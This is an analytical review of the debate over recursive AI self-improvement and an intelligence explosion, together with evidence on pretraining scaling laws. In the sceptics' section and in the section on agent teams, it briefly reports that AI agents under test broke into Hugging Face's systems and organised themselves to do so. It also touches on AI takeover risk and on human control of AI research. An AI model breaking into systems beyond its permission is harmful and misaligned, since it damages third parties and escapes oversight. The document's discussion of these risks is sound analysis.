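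For the analogy to hold, AI research needs something like a proof checker, a quick and reliable way to tell whether an idea worked. Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty lies in defining a measure that a system cannot game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that pretraining already has such a measure, the loss on text the model has not seen. He also suggests broader tests, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained on nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. Loss is easy to check, but it is an average, so it does not show which abilities have improved. The relativity test would be closer to what people care about, but researchers would have to train a new model for every method they wanted to try.

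The case also requires gains on narrow tests to carry over to other abilities. Patel gives two good examples. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also worked for general text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and the same methods now help in many other fields. But Patel has overestimated such carry-over before. In *Grant Sanderson*, he recalls asking Sanderson, a mathematics educator, three years earlier whether an AI that could win Olympiad gold would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson replied that Olympiad gold would be just another benchmark, and Patel now says Sanderson was right.

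Finally, AI has to be able to improve the training data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training texts and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better text explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Patel says most of the improvement in text came from better ways of filtering it and generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do by themselves. His case might be weaker if good data required experts in every field. The comparison covered only pretraining, so it doesn't show how much outside expertise reinforcement learning needs.

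Checking a finished proof with software also takes much less computing than finding out whether a training method works on a large model, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Researchers therefore try most ideas on small models first, but what works there can fail on larger ones, as Ardalani and colleagues found with methods for cleaning text. The analogy is strongest for ideas that a small experiment can settle.

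### How fast "runaway" would be

People who agree that AI will speed up AI research can still expect very different outcomes. The most extreme is a singularity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this requires the time for each round of AI improving AI to fall rapidly towards zero, which makes it harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. The arguments made by Kokotajlo, Clark, Christiano, Mowshowitz and Patel do not depend on such a singularity.

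A more common forecast is a short period of extremely fast progress. Christiano thinks AI could make ten years of progress in one, and gives roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. *AI 2027* makes a similar forecast. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 at more than 50%. Mowshowitz considers very fast progress in 2027 a realistic possibility.

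The weakest version of the claim is that progress will speed up and stay faster. In an October speech, Clark declared that "the singularity is here" (*In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, 2026). He meant that AI would speed up science as a whole in the coming years, after half a century in which countries needed more and more researchers to find new ideas. Yudkowsky would not have counted this as an intelligence explosion, which for him required minds better than ours to design even better minds. Clark's separate forecast about AI building its own successor also falls short of an explosion, because the successor might be only slightly better.

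Ball makes a similar distinction. Automated research could speed up progress on the same kind of AI, which might matter less than many in the industry believe, or it could produce a fundamentally different kind.

### Which steps need larger training runs

The first step of the argument depends more on larger training runs than the later steps do, because those runs helped produce the models that now do research. AI systems answered about 5% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts, at the start of 2025 and about 25% by October. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) say in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that such gains came largely without larger training runs. If models are already good enough to find better training methods, the loop could in principle continue on the chips companies already have. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation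 Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents evidence that such feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

One complication is that some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If past progress came partly from methods like this, it depended on growing compute, and research would yield less once compute stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. This is a guess about how companies keep their records, and he asks them to publish the figures.

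Even without larger final runs, researchers need chips for experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that current trends point to an AI that can develop its own successor "given enough compute", but that this is not inevitable. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in the Economist article that Hindustan Times republished that heavy demand for AI products could slow AI-driven research by leaving less computing capacity for it.

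### Weak points and testable premises

Several people who hold this view openly acknowledge its weakest point. Clark said in the spring that no AI had yet come up with an idea as important as the transformer. By October he thought self-improving AI was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, partly because of a new test of research judgement. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that the best model beat a baseline set by 24 human experts, at about a thirtieth of their cost per attempt. But the test covered only designing experiments and interpreting results, not choosing which problems to work on, where Clark's earlier doubt matters most.

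The forecasts are also unstable. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original AI 2027 model had, partly because the project now expected less help from AI along the way. A few months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates about a year and a half earlier. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable, but changes this large show how much the forecasts depend on a few uncertain inputs. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says there is no quantitative model or comparable past event for judging the risk of an AI takeover, so any probability is a personal opinion. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version of METR's report, so outsiders cannot check the claim that there are no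 bottlenecks.

The case for runaway progress therefore depends on five premises that evidence could support or undermine:

- AI can learn to choose good research problems as well as carry out the engineering. If people still have to pick the problems after AI has taken over the coding, they will set the pace.
- Improvements on easily checked measures, such as loss or test scores, make AI better at work that is hard to score.
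- Methods that AI discovers in small, cheap experiments still help in the largest models.
- Each improvement speeds up research by enough to make up for good ideas becoming harder to find and for limits on chips.
- These gains continue well beyond human ability. If they fade soon after AI matches the best researchers, the result would be a burst of fast progress that then slows down.

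## The case that the singularity framing is unsupported

Most critics of the singularity accept that AI is improving very fast. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, expects faster progress than in nearly any other technology but sees little evidence for a sudden leap to superintelligence. Williams calls this outlook responsible scepticism, because it accepts recent results and doesn't assume that people have some ability no machine could copy. Critics dispute different parts of the forecast, including what "singularity" means and how strong the feedback loop would be, so their objections have to be judged separately.

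### A claim nobody has defined

In late July 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told readers of *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* not to take Altman and Musk seriously, partly because, as far as he knew, none of the executives using the word had said what it meant. This is unfair to Hassabis, who had explained his meaning in May, but it is a reasonable complaint about Altman and Musk. Unless someone says what would count as a singularity, no observation can show whether one has arrived.

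Marcus then checked 2026 against several definitions himself and concluded that it met none of them. Kurzweil predicted that people would merge with computers, and they have not. Technology has not escaped human control either, since people can still switch it off. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marcus pointed out that a person had started the test and that a physical firewall would have stopped the agents. For Good's definition, he used ten tasks from a bet about what human-level AI should be able to do and found that current AI could manage at most two.

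That count predates Claude helping prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, and such counts go out of date quickly. But even a historic proof falls well short of Good's definition, which covers every intellectual activity.

"Singularity" has an exact meaning in mathematics, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses, so careless use of the word by executives does not make every claim about a singularity vague. But no record of past growth can establish that a quantity is heading for infinity at some date, because a slower curve could always fit the same record. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained* (2026), suggests looking at recursive self-improvement instead, because whether a system is improving its own successor without human direction is a yes-or-no question. This works only if people agree on what the term means. By Ord's broad definition, which doesn't require AI to work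 alone, the threshold has already been crossed, while Altman's 2025 essay described only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement.

Marcus's objection therefore counts heavily against announcements that the singularity has arrived. It has much less force against forecasts that people could check, such as Patel's prediction that automated research will produce about six years of progress in one year.

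### No single ladder of intelligence

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, object to the idea of machines "overtaking" people because they think human and machine abilities don't belong on the same scale. The Week reports their argument that AI far exceeds people at some tasks but fails at others that any child can do. Because chatbots talk as people do, users imagine a mind that is catching up with ours. In *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity*, Riemer and Peter (2026) describe the systems as doing what people built them to do, extremely fast, and sometimes in ways that nobody remembered to prevent. They see the Hugging Face breach as a security failure at OpenAI, not a sign of superintelligence.

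Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026) applies the objection to two well-known claims. Altman has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, then extrapolated the trend. Both claims require a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of intelligence, and the essay argues that nobody has shown that such a scale exists. School grades are not such a scale, because children go through a series of different changes between preschool and high school.

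Current AI is uneven in its abilities. Bostrom, who sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, told Business Insider that using today's systems is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day, because the systems cannot keep learning as they work.

However, an intelligence explosion may not need a single scale of intelligence. Good's machine is better than people at each activity, a definition that works even if the activities can't be combined into one score. The feedback loop requires only that AI become better at AI research. Some differences on a capability index also have a fairly concrete meaning. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a model scoring five points higher on the ECI can complete software tasks that take a person twice as long.

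The objection is stronger against the forecast's next step, from excellent AI research to mastery of everything else. A system might be superb at designing training runs but poor at running a hospital. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped refit DeepMind's scaling formula, made a related point in a 2025 interview with Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*. He compared the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines became much more powerful, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also changed, and growth depended on the combination. Besiroglu still expects AI to bring explosive economic growth, but he objects to the emphasis on intelligence.

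### Real research and its rising cost

In a September 2026 essay, Naam argues that the self-improvement loop may not be strong enough to run away, even if AI does all the research and progress is fast. He divides self-improvement into five types. In the first, AI makes human researchers more productive. In the next three, AI becomes increasingly independent, but returns still diminish. Only the fifth runs away. Naam thinks the industry has made real progress on the first two types. He expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but he doubts that this will lead to the fifth type without a major conceptual breakthrough.

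Naam first points to a gap between benchmarks and real work. OpenAI published figures on how often its models finished internal research tasks without human help. They succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes. Benchmarks suggest the models should handle much longer tasks. Using Epoch AI's rule of thumb, Naam estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol should manage four-hour tasks at the same 80% success rate and GPT-6 Astra 11-hour tasks, which are 16 and 44 times as long as the 15-minute research tasks. The AI 2027 scenario had also forecast about 11 hours for July 2026. Anthropic's models collaborate on or lead more than 90% of its research and development tasks, but the company reported no cases of AI completing such tasks entirely by itself.

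Naam acknowledges that the comparison mixes different kinds of task. It may also mix different kinds of success, since a benchmark usually measures only whether the final answer passes, while a researcher may step in to save time on a task the model would eventually have finished. Even if the task length is short today, it could soon be long. Williams cites METR measurements in which the length of software tasks that models complete half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024. At that rate, 15 minutes would become a full working day in five doublings, or 15 to 20 months. OpenAI's results showed no clear sign of such growth, as July's were about the same as the average for the whole period. But researchers may have been giving better models harder work, which would hide an improvement.

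The other part of Naam's case is that each further gain requires far more resources than the last. In a second essay, published in October, Naam recalls that tokens used per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments grew as a power of tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens. These figures are rough, because researchers also use tokens for writing, analysis and checking, and one well-designed experiment can be worth more than ten poor ones. They still show that AI activity is a misleading measure of research.

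Naam concludes that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that each unit of progress has become more expensive. A much older post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, gives a mathematical example of a loop that never explodes. Suppose a machine's intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to log I. Smarter machines then improve faster, but intelligence after time T grows only like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. The post argues that diminishing returns of this kind are very plausible, based on computational complexity theory and chess programs. Both the post and Naam leave open whether AI design works the same way, and Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

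### What more agents add

Even if a single AI researcher is no better than a human one, a company could run millions of copies, which Dario Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The benefit depends on how much extra workers speed up research, and Naam argues that forecasts of an explosion assume far too large a speedup. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by about 2.6, for a given level of software. If that held at every scale, a hundred times the labour would make software improve nearly 600 times as fast.

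Naam sets out a ladder of less generous possibilities:

| How output responds to more input | What it takes to get more |
|---|---|
| Linear | Twice the input gives twice the output |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | Doubling output takes 4 times the input |
| Power law, exponent 0.2 | Doubling output takes 32 times the input |
| Power law, exponent 0.1 | Doubling output takes 1,024 times the input |
| Logarithmic | Each tenfold increase in input adds the same fixed amount |
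| Worse than logarithmic | Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, and output may stop rising |

Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams of agents puts their gains on hard problems in the last two rows of the table. Extra agents finish many separate jobs sooner, but they only slightly raise the difficulty of the problems a group can solve, and sometimes don't raise it at all. Logarithmic returns are too weak to keep the loop going if each doubling of software efficiency needs a fixed percentage more research than the last. Naam admits there is less experimental data than he would like. He also extends his curves to a billion agents, about 100,000 times as many as OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, and extrapolation that far is very uncertain.

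The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* (2026) reports that a single agent almost always matched or beat the best team of agents when both used the same total compute. The Stanford researchers tested four models on two benchmarks that require several steps of reasoning. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team, including debates and chains in which each agent passes its work to the next. The teams apparently lost information at each handover. Teams did better when the researchers had badly corrupted the text, and they helped weaker models more. These results weaken the case for dividing a fixed amount of compute among agents, but a company that adds agents usually adds compute as well.

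In the other experiment, researchers linked to NTT Research and Harvard had agents guess a national flag when each could see only part of it. According to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence to agree on, and larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming one another's guesses. The game ended once 85% of the agents had agreed for three rounds in a row, so it rewarded consensus. In mathematics, only one agent needs to find a proof and a program can check it, so disagreement among the others would do less harm.

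The best-known example on the other side is OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, which took about 10,000 agents working at the same time. Naam responds that we can't tell from the number of agents how much the additional ones contributed. Measuring that would take comparable runs with 100 or 1,000 agents.

Training may also change how much larger groups of agents help. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* (2026) reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, giving them tools to send messages and rewarding them for reaching goals together. During the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents formed teams and divided up the work without being told to. Experiments on models that never learned to cooperate may therefore underestimate what later models can do together, much as early tests of language models underestimated what they could do after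 learning to reason at length. But even in this optimistic account, larger groups help only "up to a point".

The disagreement is largely about what kind of work AI research requires. Patel believes most progress comes from thousands of small improvements, in which case agents that only speed up the work would be very useful. Naam expects progress to depend on rare new concepts, and if so, adding more similar agents may just mean that they keep trying the same ideas.

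### Friction that grows with complexity

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks AI models will help build better models, but that the process will lose some efficiency in each round. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), he says runaway improvement requires models that keep building better models, larger gains each time, and no loss of efficiency. He expects several kinds of friction to prevent runaway improvement.

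Lambert argues that agents are best at improving a single number, such as the loss on a test set, while a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, particularly without damaging the model's other abilities. He remembers similar excitement about AutoML, software that searched for better network designs and settings, but it never changed his own job as a doctoral student. He also expects companies to keep arguing about who gets the chips. They may let agents run small experiments costing less than $1 million a day, but they are unlikely to let them control billions of dollars of computing power unsupervised.

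Lambert also worries about coordinating agents. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four, some researchers can use 30 or 40, and very few could think of tasks for 300 or 400 every day. He uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to explain the limit:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that can be split up and n is the number of workers. If 90% of a project can be split up, 100 agents make it about 9.2 times as fast, but 10,000 agents make it only about 10 times as fast, because the other 10% of the work still takes as long as before.

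One of Lambert's readers at Interconnects asked whether this friction is permanent. The question matters because the formula treats p as fixed. If AI learned to do half of the remaining tenth in parallel, the limit would rise from 10 to 20. Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, instead argues that AI already works about ten times as fast as people and does not stop at night, so each automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work in a week. That would speed up even work that has to happen in sequence, but not a training experiment that occupies the chips for three weeks.

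Neither side has settled how quickly better technology makes it possible to use more research effort at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the usual case for an explosion leaves this out, which makes forecasts of when one would happen particularly doubtful. It still concludes that automated research will probably produce an explosion eventually.

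Lambert also borrows the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder the next step becomes. The passage he quotes supports this with patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patents are weak evidence, since their number depends on law and business habits as well as on invention, and the data cover only human inventors. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* considers another reply, that returns may diminish only within the current way of building AI, and a sufficiently capable AI might find a new one. Technologik expects some of this in the next decade, at first with people and AI working together. Lambert doubts that AI will make such discoveries soon.

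He still expected 2026 to bring a huge step forward, and thought AI might soon be able to replace most remote workers. He predicted that in hindsight progress would look more like a straight line than an exponential. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is an early sign against his prediction.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball accepts that METR's finding is good evidence of feedback but thinks people are worrying about the wrong kind. He distinguishes two kinds of recursion in the November 2026 issue of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, railways carried materials for new railways, and programmers write software with software. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development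 of its successor on its own. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened. Even people don't do it, since parents pass on knowledge to their children but don't design better brains for them.

Ball sees plenty of weak recursion at AI companies and almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR's estimate was for "well-specified tasks", and he suspects that human researchers usually did the specifying, following goals set by human managers. He also points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that companies have greatly increased the inference compute they use for coding, designing experiments and generating training data. On this view, a company's budget limits how fast the feedback can go.

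Ball works at OpenAI, although he says the views are his own. His argument suits the company because he uses it to oppose bans on using AI to improve AI. But he supports outside evaluators inside the largest companies, public reports of worrying incidents, and laws to keep people in practical control of AI development.

The weakness of the argument is that weak recursion can still be extremely fast, so Ball's distinction is a better guide to who is in control than to how fast AI will improve. If people did one twentieth of the work and AI did the rest almost instantly, then by Amdahl's law progress would be up to 20 times as fast as before, with people still choosing every goal. This is well above the sixfold speed-up Patel forecasts. Ball himself says weak recursion could bring faster gains over the coming year than any so far, and could make AI considerably more dangerous in fields such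 as biology and code-breaking.

The line may also be temporary. In February, Ball reported in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that OpenAI planned to have hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months and a fully automated workforce in about two years. OpenAI has since said that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe.

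### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) rejects treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent. In their sense, a normal technology can transform the world, as electricity did. But electricity took decades to do so because factories and households had to reorganise around it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in much the same way. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that a normal technology can still be surprising, and say it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and AI 2027.

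Narayanan returned to the subject in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how far AI had taken over its research. He warned against assuming that each in a series of separate achievements leads to the next. People can delegate a task to AI without automating it, and can automate many tasks without automating the whole process. An automated process may not bring faster progress, and faster progress may not feed back on itself strongly enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

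Narayanan's main example is software companies. AI now writes nearly all the code at many of them. Companies release software moderately faster, but it isn't clear that users are better off, and companies still need engineers, whom people a year earlier had expected this change to make obsolete. He expects AI research to change in the same way, with AI taking over any task that someone can specify and people doing the essential but hard-to-describe work between those tasks. He also warns that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and that researchers who use similar models may end up with similar ideas.

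Slow adoption does not rule out an intelligence explosion, because AI companies could improve their models inside their own data centres long before hospitals or law firms changed how they work. Narayanan answers that the bottlenecks lie outside the AI, so even a system that improved itself would not necessarily become superintelligent. Adoption may also be faster than the comparison suggests. Noahpinion cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines which found that a technology raised productivity very quickly wherever it became worth using. The whole economy can still take decades to change, because factories reach that point at different times. If AI became good enough for most jobs at about the same time, the delay could be much shorter.

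### Whether it matters if there is an explosion

The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, argues that whether an intelligence explosion happens matters less than people think, because steady progress alone leads to superhuman AI. He doubts that people living through steady progress could tell it from an explosion, and he does not say whether an explosion will happen.

Smith also thinks that slowing down would achieve little if an explosion is possible. Halving the pace of progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. The world would still reach the threshold, and safety research would then immediately fall behind. Only a complete halt would prevent this, and he does not believe governments could bring one about.

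Smith probably undervalues time. Two to five more years could be enough to pass laws, test safeguards or learn from a serious accident. He also assumes the explosion happens automatically once AI reaches a certain level of ability, but a company has to choose to let AI run the whole research process. Narayanan considers that choice a better target for regulation than compute or intelligence. He argues that more capable AI need not mean less human control as long as people have to take part at many points. If he is right, it matters a great deal whether companies let AI run the whole process, even if progress is equally fast either way.

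### If progress is accelerating

Proof that AI progress is speeding up would weaken Lambert's forecast most, because he expects nearly linear progress. It would also remove one of Naam's September arguments, that there was no sign of acceleration yet. Naam's main argument could survive, because progress can accelerate without leading to runaway growth. This would happen if automation doubled the speed of research once and then had no further effect. His main argument would fail only if AI kept speeding up its own development, by enough each time to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

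A steeper line on a benchmark would not answer the objections about definitions and about a single scale, because it does not show what the benchmark measures. Ball already expects acceleration, and only evidence that AI was choosing the goals as well as doing the work would count against his view. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much faster research and still expect hospitals and factories to change slowly. Smith's claim that superhuman AI is coming either way would become easier to defend, although people would have less time to prepare for it.

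Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but he thinks none of their arguments is decisive and governments should allow for the possibility that the sceptics are wrong. In his view, even the best arguments concern only speed and scale. They are compatible with a future in which AI does most AI research, exceeds people at a wide but uneven range of tasks, and transforms society over decades instead of months.

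## Whether larger pretraining runs still deliver

Larger pretraining runs are worth their cost only if loss keeps falling roughly as the scaling laws predict and lower loss makes models better at tasks people care about. There is good evidence that loss keeps falling this way, but most of it comes from open projects with much smaller runs than those of the leading companies. The evidence that lower loss improves performance on those tasks is mixed.

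### Forecasts made before the run

The best test of a scaling law is a forecast published before the large run starts, because nobody can then adjust the curve to fit the result. Marin, an open AI project that began at Stanford, publishes such forecasts and lets anyone watch the loss during training. Training each of its Delphi models took between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. The team fitted a curve to smaller models and used it to predict the final loss of the largest, which had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the result and took 300 times less compute than the run, according to Marin's model description *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*.

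Marin's later models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One has 129 billion parameters, with 16 billion active, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Another has 67 billion, with 2 billion active, and was trained on 10 trillion. Training each one took about 10²³ operations. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that both finished within 1% of their target loss.

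These errors matter because the gains from scale are also small. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers total loss by less than 3%. An error of 1% is therefore more than a third of that gain, and an error of 0.2% is about 7% of it. The comparison is rough because Marin used different text, but it suggests that the Delphi forecast was precise enough to guide a spending decision and that the other two were less clearly so.

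Marin's largest run so far trained a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. It used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, four times Chinchilla's compute. According to Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's engineers, the team published a forecast based on runs 300 times smaller (*Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). In early September, a couple of weeks into training, Hall wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that the run was matching its predictions and going "almost boringly well". Pretraining finished on 5 November. This is a less clean test than Delphi because the team changed the mix of text partway through. The team had also planned to keep improving the model during the run, so it treated the forecast as a minimum.

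A forecast also assumes that training stays stable. Dial describes a small test model that seemed fine until the team raised one learning rate by 20%. The largest spike in the training signal for the affected parameters then grew from about 6 times the median to about 60 times, and a 40% increase took it to about 700 times. The team fixed this before the large run and kept close to designs that had already trained smoothly. Its results show that loss is predictable for a well-tested recipe, but not that any larger model will follow the scaling curve.

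Poor tuning can hide a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, they could not fit a reliable law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Poor tuning may therefore explain some reported failures of scaling laws. Even with good tuning, small errors compound the further the curve is extrapolated, which is consistent with the growing errors that Li and Maddison found in the Chinchilla formula.

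### How much the companies disclose

The leading companies train models at a much larger scale. Some outside estimates put a 2025 run by Musk's xAI near 10²⁶ operations, about 40 times Marin's largest, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Companies usually treat loss figures from such runs as trade secrets, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes.

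OpenAI made an exception in late 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the losses of the company's models after pretraining and before any later training, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models are below 0.8, including one at about 0.76. The typical probability a model gives to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76.

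The figures show that pretraining has continued to improve at the frontier. They do not test a scaling law, because that would also require the compute spent on each model and a forecast made beforehand. Nobody knows the irreducible loss on this code either, as Pachocki acknowledges in a list of weaknesses that Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Depending on that floor, the same drop in loss could be a modest achievement or an enormous one. Suppose a company wanted to get from 0.91 to 0.76 by adding compute alone, and loss on code followed the refitted Chinchilla exponent. It would need about 13 times the compute if the floor were 0.50, and about 125 times if the floor were 0.65.

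### From loss to test scores

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) used results from an earlier study of 46 tasks to check whether models' scores improved steadily as loss fell. Scores did so on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, they jumped suddenly, moved erratically, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or got worse as loss fell.

The trends also changed with the text researchers used to measure loss. On a test of answering questions in conversation, models pretrained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models pretrained on another when researchers measured loss on web text, but slower when they measured it on computer code. Small differences in the tests mattered too. In one study, scores on a test of common sense rose and fell as loss improved, while in another, with more answer choices per question, they followed a clean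 curve. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may remove some of these problems, and say their finding applies to current practice.

Test scores are hard to predict partly because of how answers are marked. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 10%, and one wrong answer 40%. A larger model raises the right answer to 20%, and a still larger one to 35%, but the wrong answer stays at 40%. All three models score zero, although the third is close to getting the question right. A slightly better model then scores full marks, and the ability seems to have appeared suddenly. Marin found this pattern in its Delphi models. Below about 10²¹ operations, scores stayed near chance while the underlying probabilities improved smoothly. Marin therefore predicts the probabilities from compute and then converts them into scores, using a curve fitted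 to other developers' models.

The format of test questions also has a large effect on results. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared three formats for MMLU, the exam questions used to test Chinchilla. When models only had to choose a letter, the best score was 82.0%, but scale explained 28% of the variation in loss on the answers. When they had to continue the text with the answer, scale explained 68%, but the best score fell to 57.7%. When they gave both the letter and the full answer, scale explained 61% and the best score was 81.3%. Some of the irregular results in earlier studies may therefore come from the tests more than from the models.

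*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports more encouraging results. For models with up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens, a formula with only two constants predicted scores directly from the training budget, provided the number of tokens per parameter stayed the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites other work showing that models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they learned from the same text, even when their size and design differ. A lower loss from a bigger run on the same text therefore suggests better abilities, but developers rarely keep the text the same, and losses from models trained on different text are hard to compare.

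*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used a small neural network to predict task scores instead of a simple formula. The researchers trained it on 144 pretraining runs, covering six model sizes and 24 collections of text. Given a new run's scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model assigned to individual tokens, the network predicted the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss.

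The average loss evidently hides useful information, but most of the network's improvement over the curves came from past scores. On ten standard tasks, a version given no loss figures achieved about four fifths of the full version's improvement. Predicting the rest of a run that has already started is also easier than predicting the scores of a much larger model before its training begins. The network would help a company decide whether to stop a disappointing run early, but would be less useful for deciding whether to build a model ten times larger.

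### Who gains from scale

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of text. Held and colleagues trained 255 models, with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations each, on three collections of text. They compared the error on one kind of text with the error on a baseline:

G = γF^Δ

Here G is the ratio of the two errors, F is compute, γ sets the initial gap, and Δ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If the text of interest starts out harder than the baseline, the gap narrows with scale when Δ is negative and widens when Δ is positive.

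Models' performance became more even across school and university subjects as scale increased. In models trained on openly licensed text, performance on humanities questions started 29% behind performance on science and engineering questions but came within 5% at the largest scale. Among varieties of English, each tenfold increase in compute narrowed the gap between Canadian and American English by 0.3 to 0.5%, but widened the gap with American English by 0.3 to 0.8% for Nigerian English and by 0.5 to 0.9% for Sri Lankan English. Models improved on every variety, but varieties from countries with fewer English speakers online tended to fall further behind.

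These models were trained with thousands of times less compute than Chinchilla, so the exact rates may not apply to leading models. But the direction is plausible, since training data contains less text from smaller online populations. A larger run may be noticeably better value for a company whose customers write American English than for one whose customers are in Lagos, even at the same average loss.

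### The largest runs from 2024 to 2026

Most public knowledge of AI companies' largest training runs comes from press reports and outside estimates. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* recounts several stories from November 2024, based on sources inside the labs, reporting that ever-bigger models were bringing diminishing returns. The Information reported that Orion, which OpenAI intended as the successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was late.

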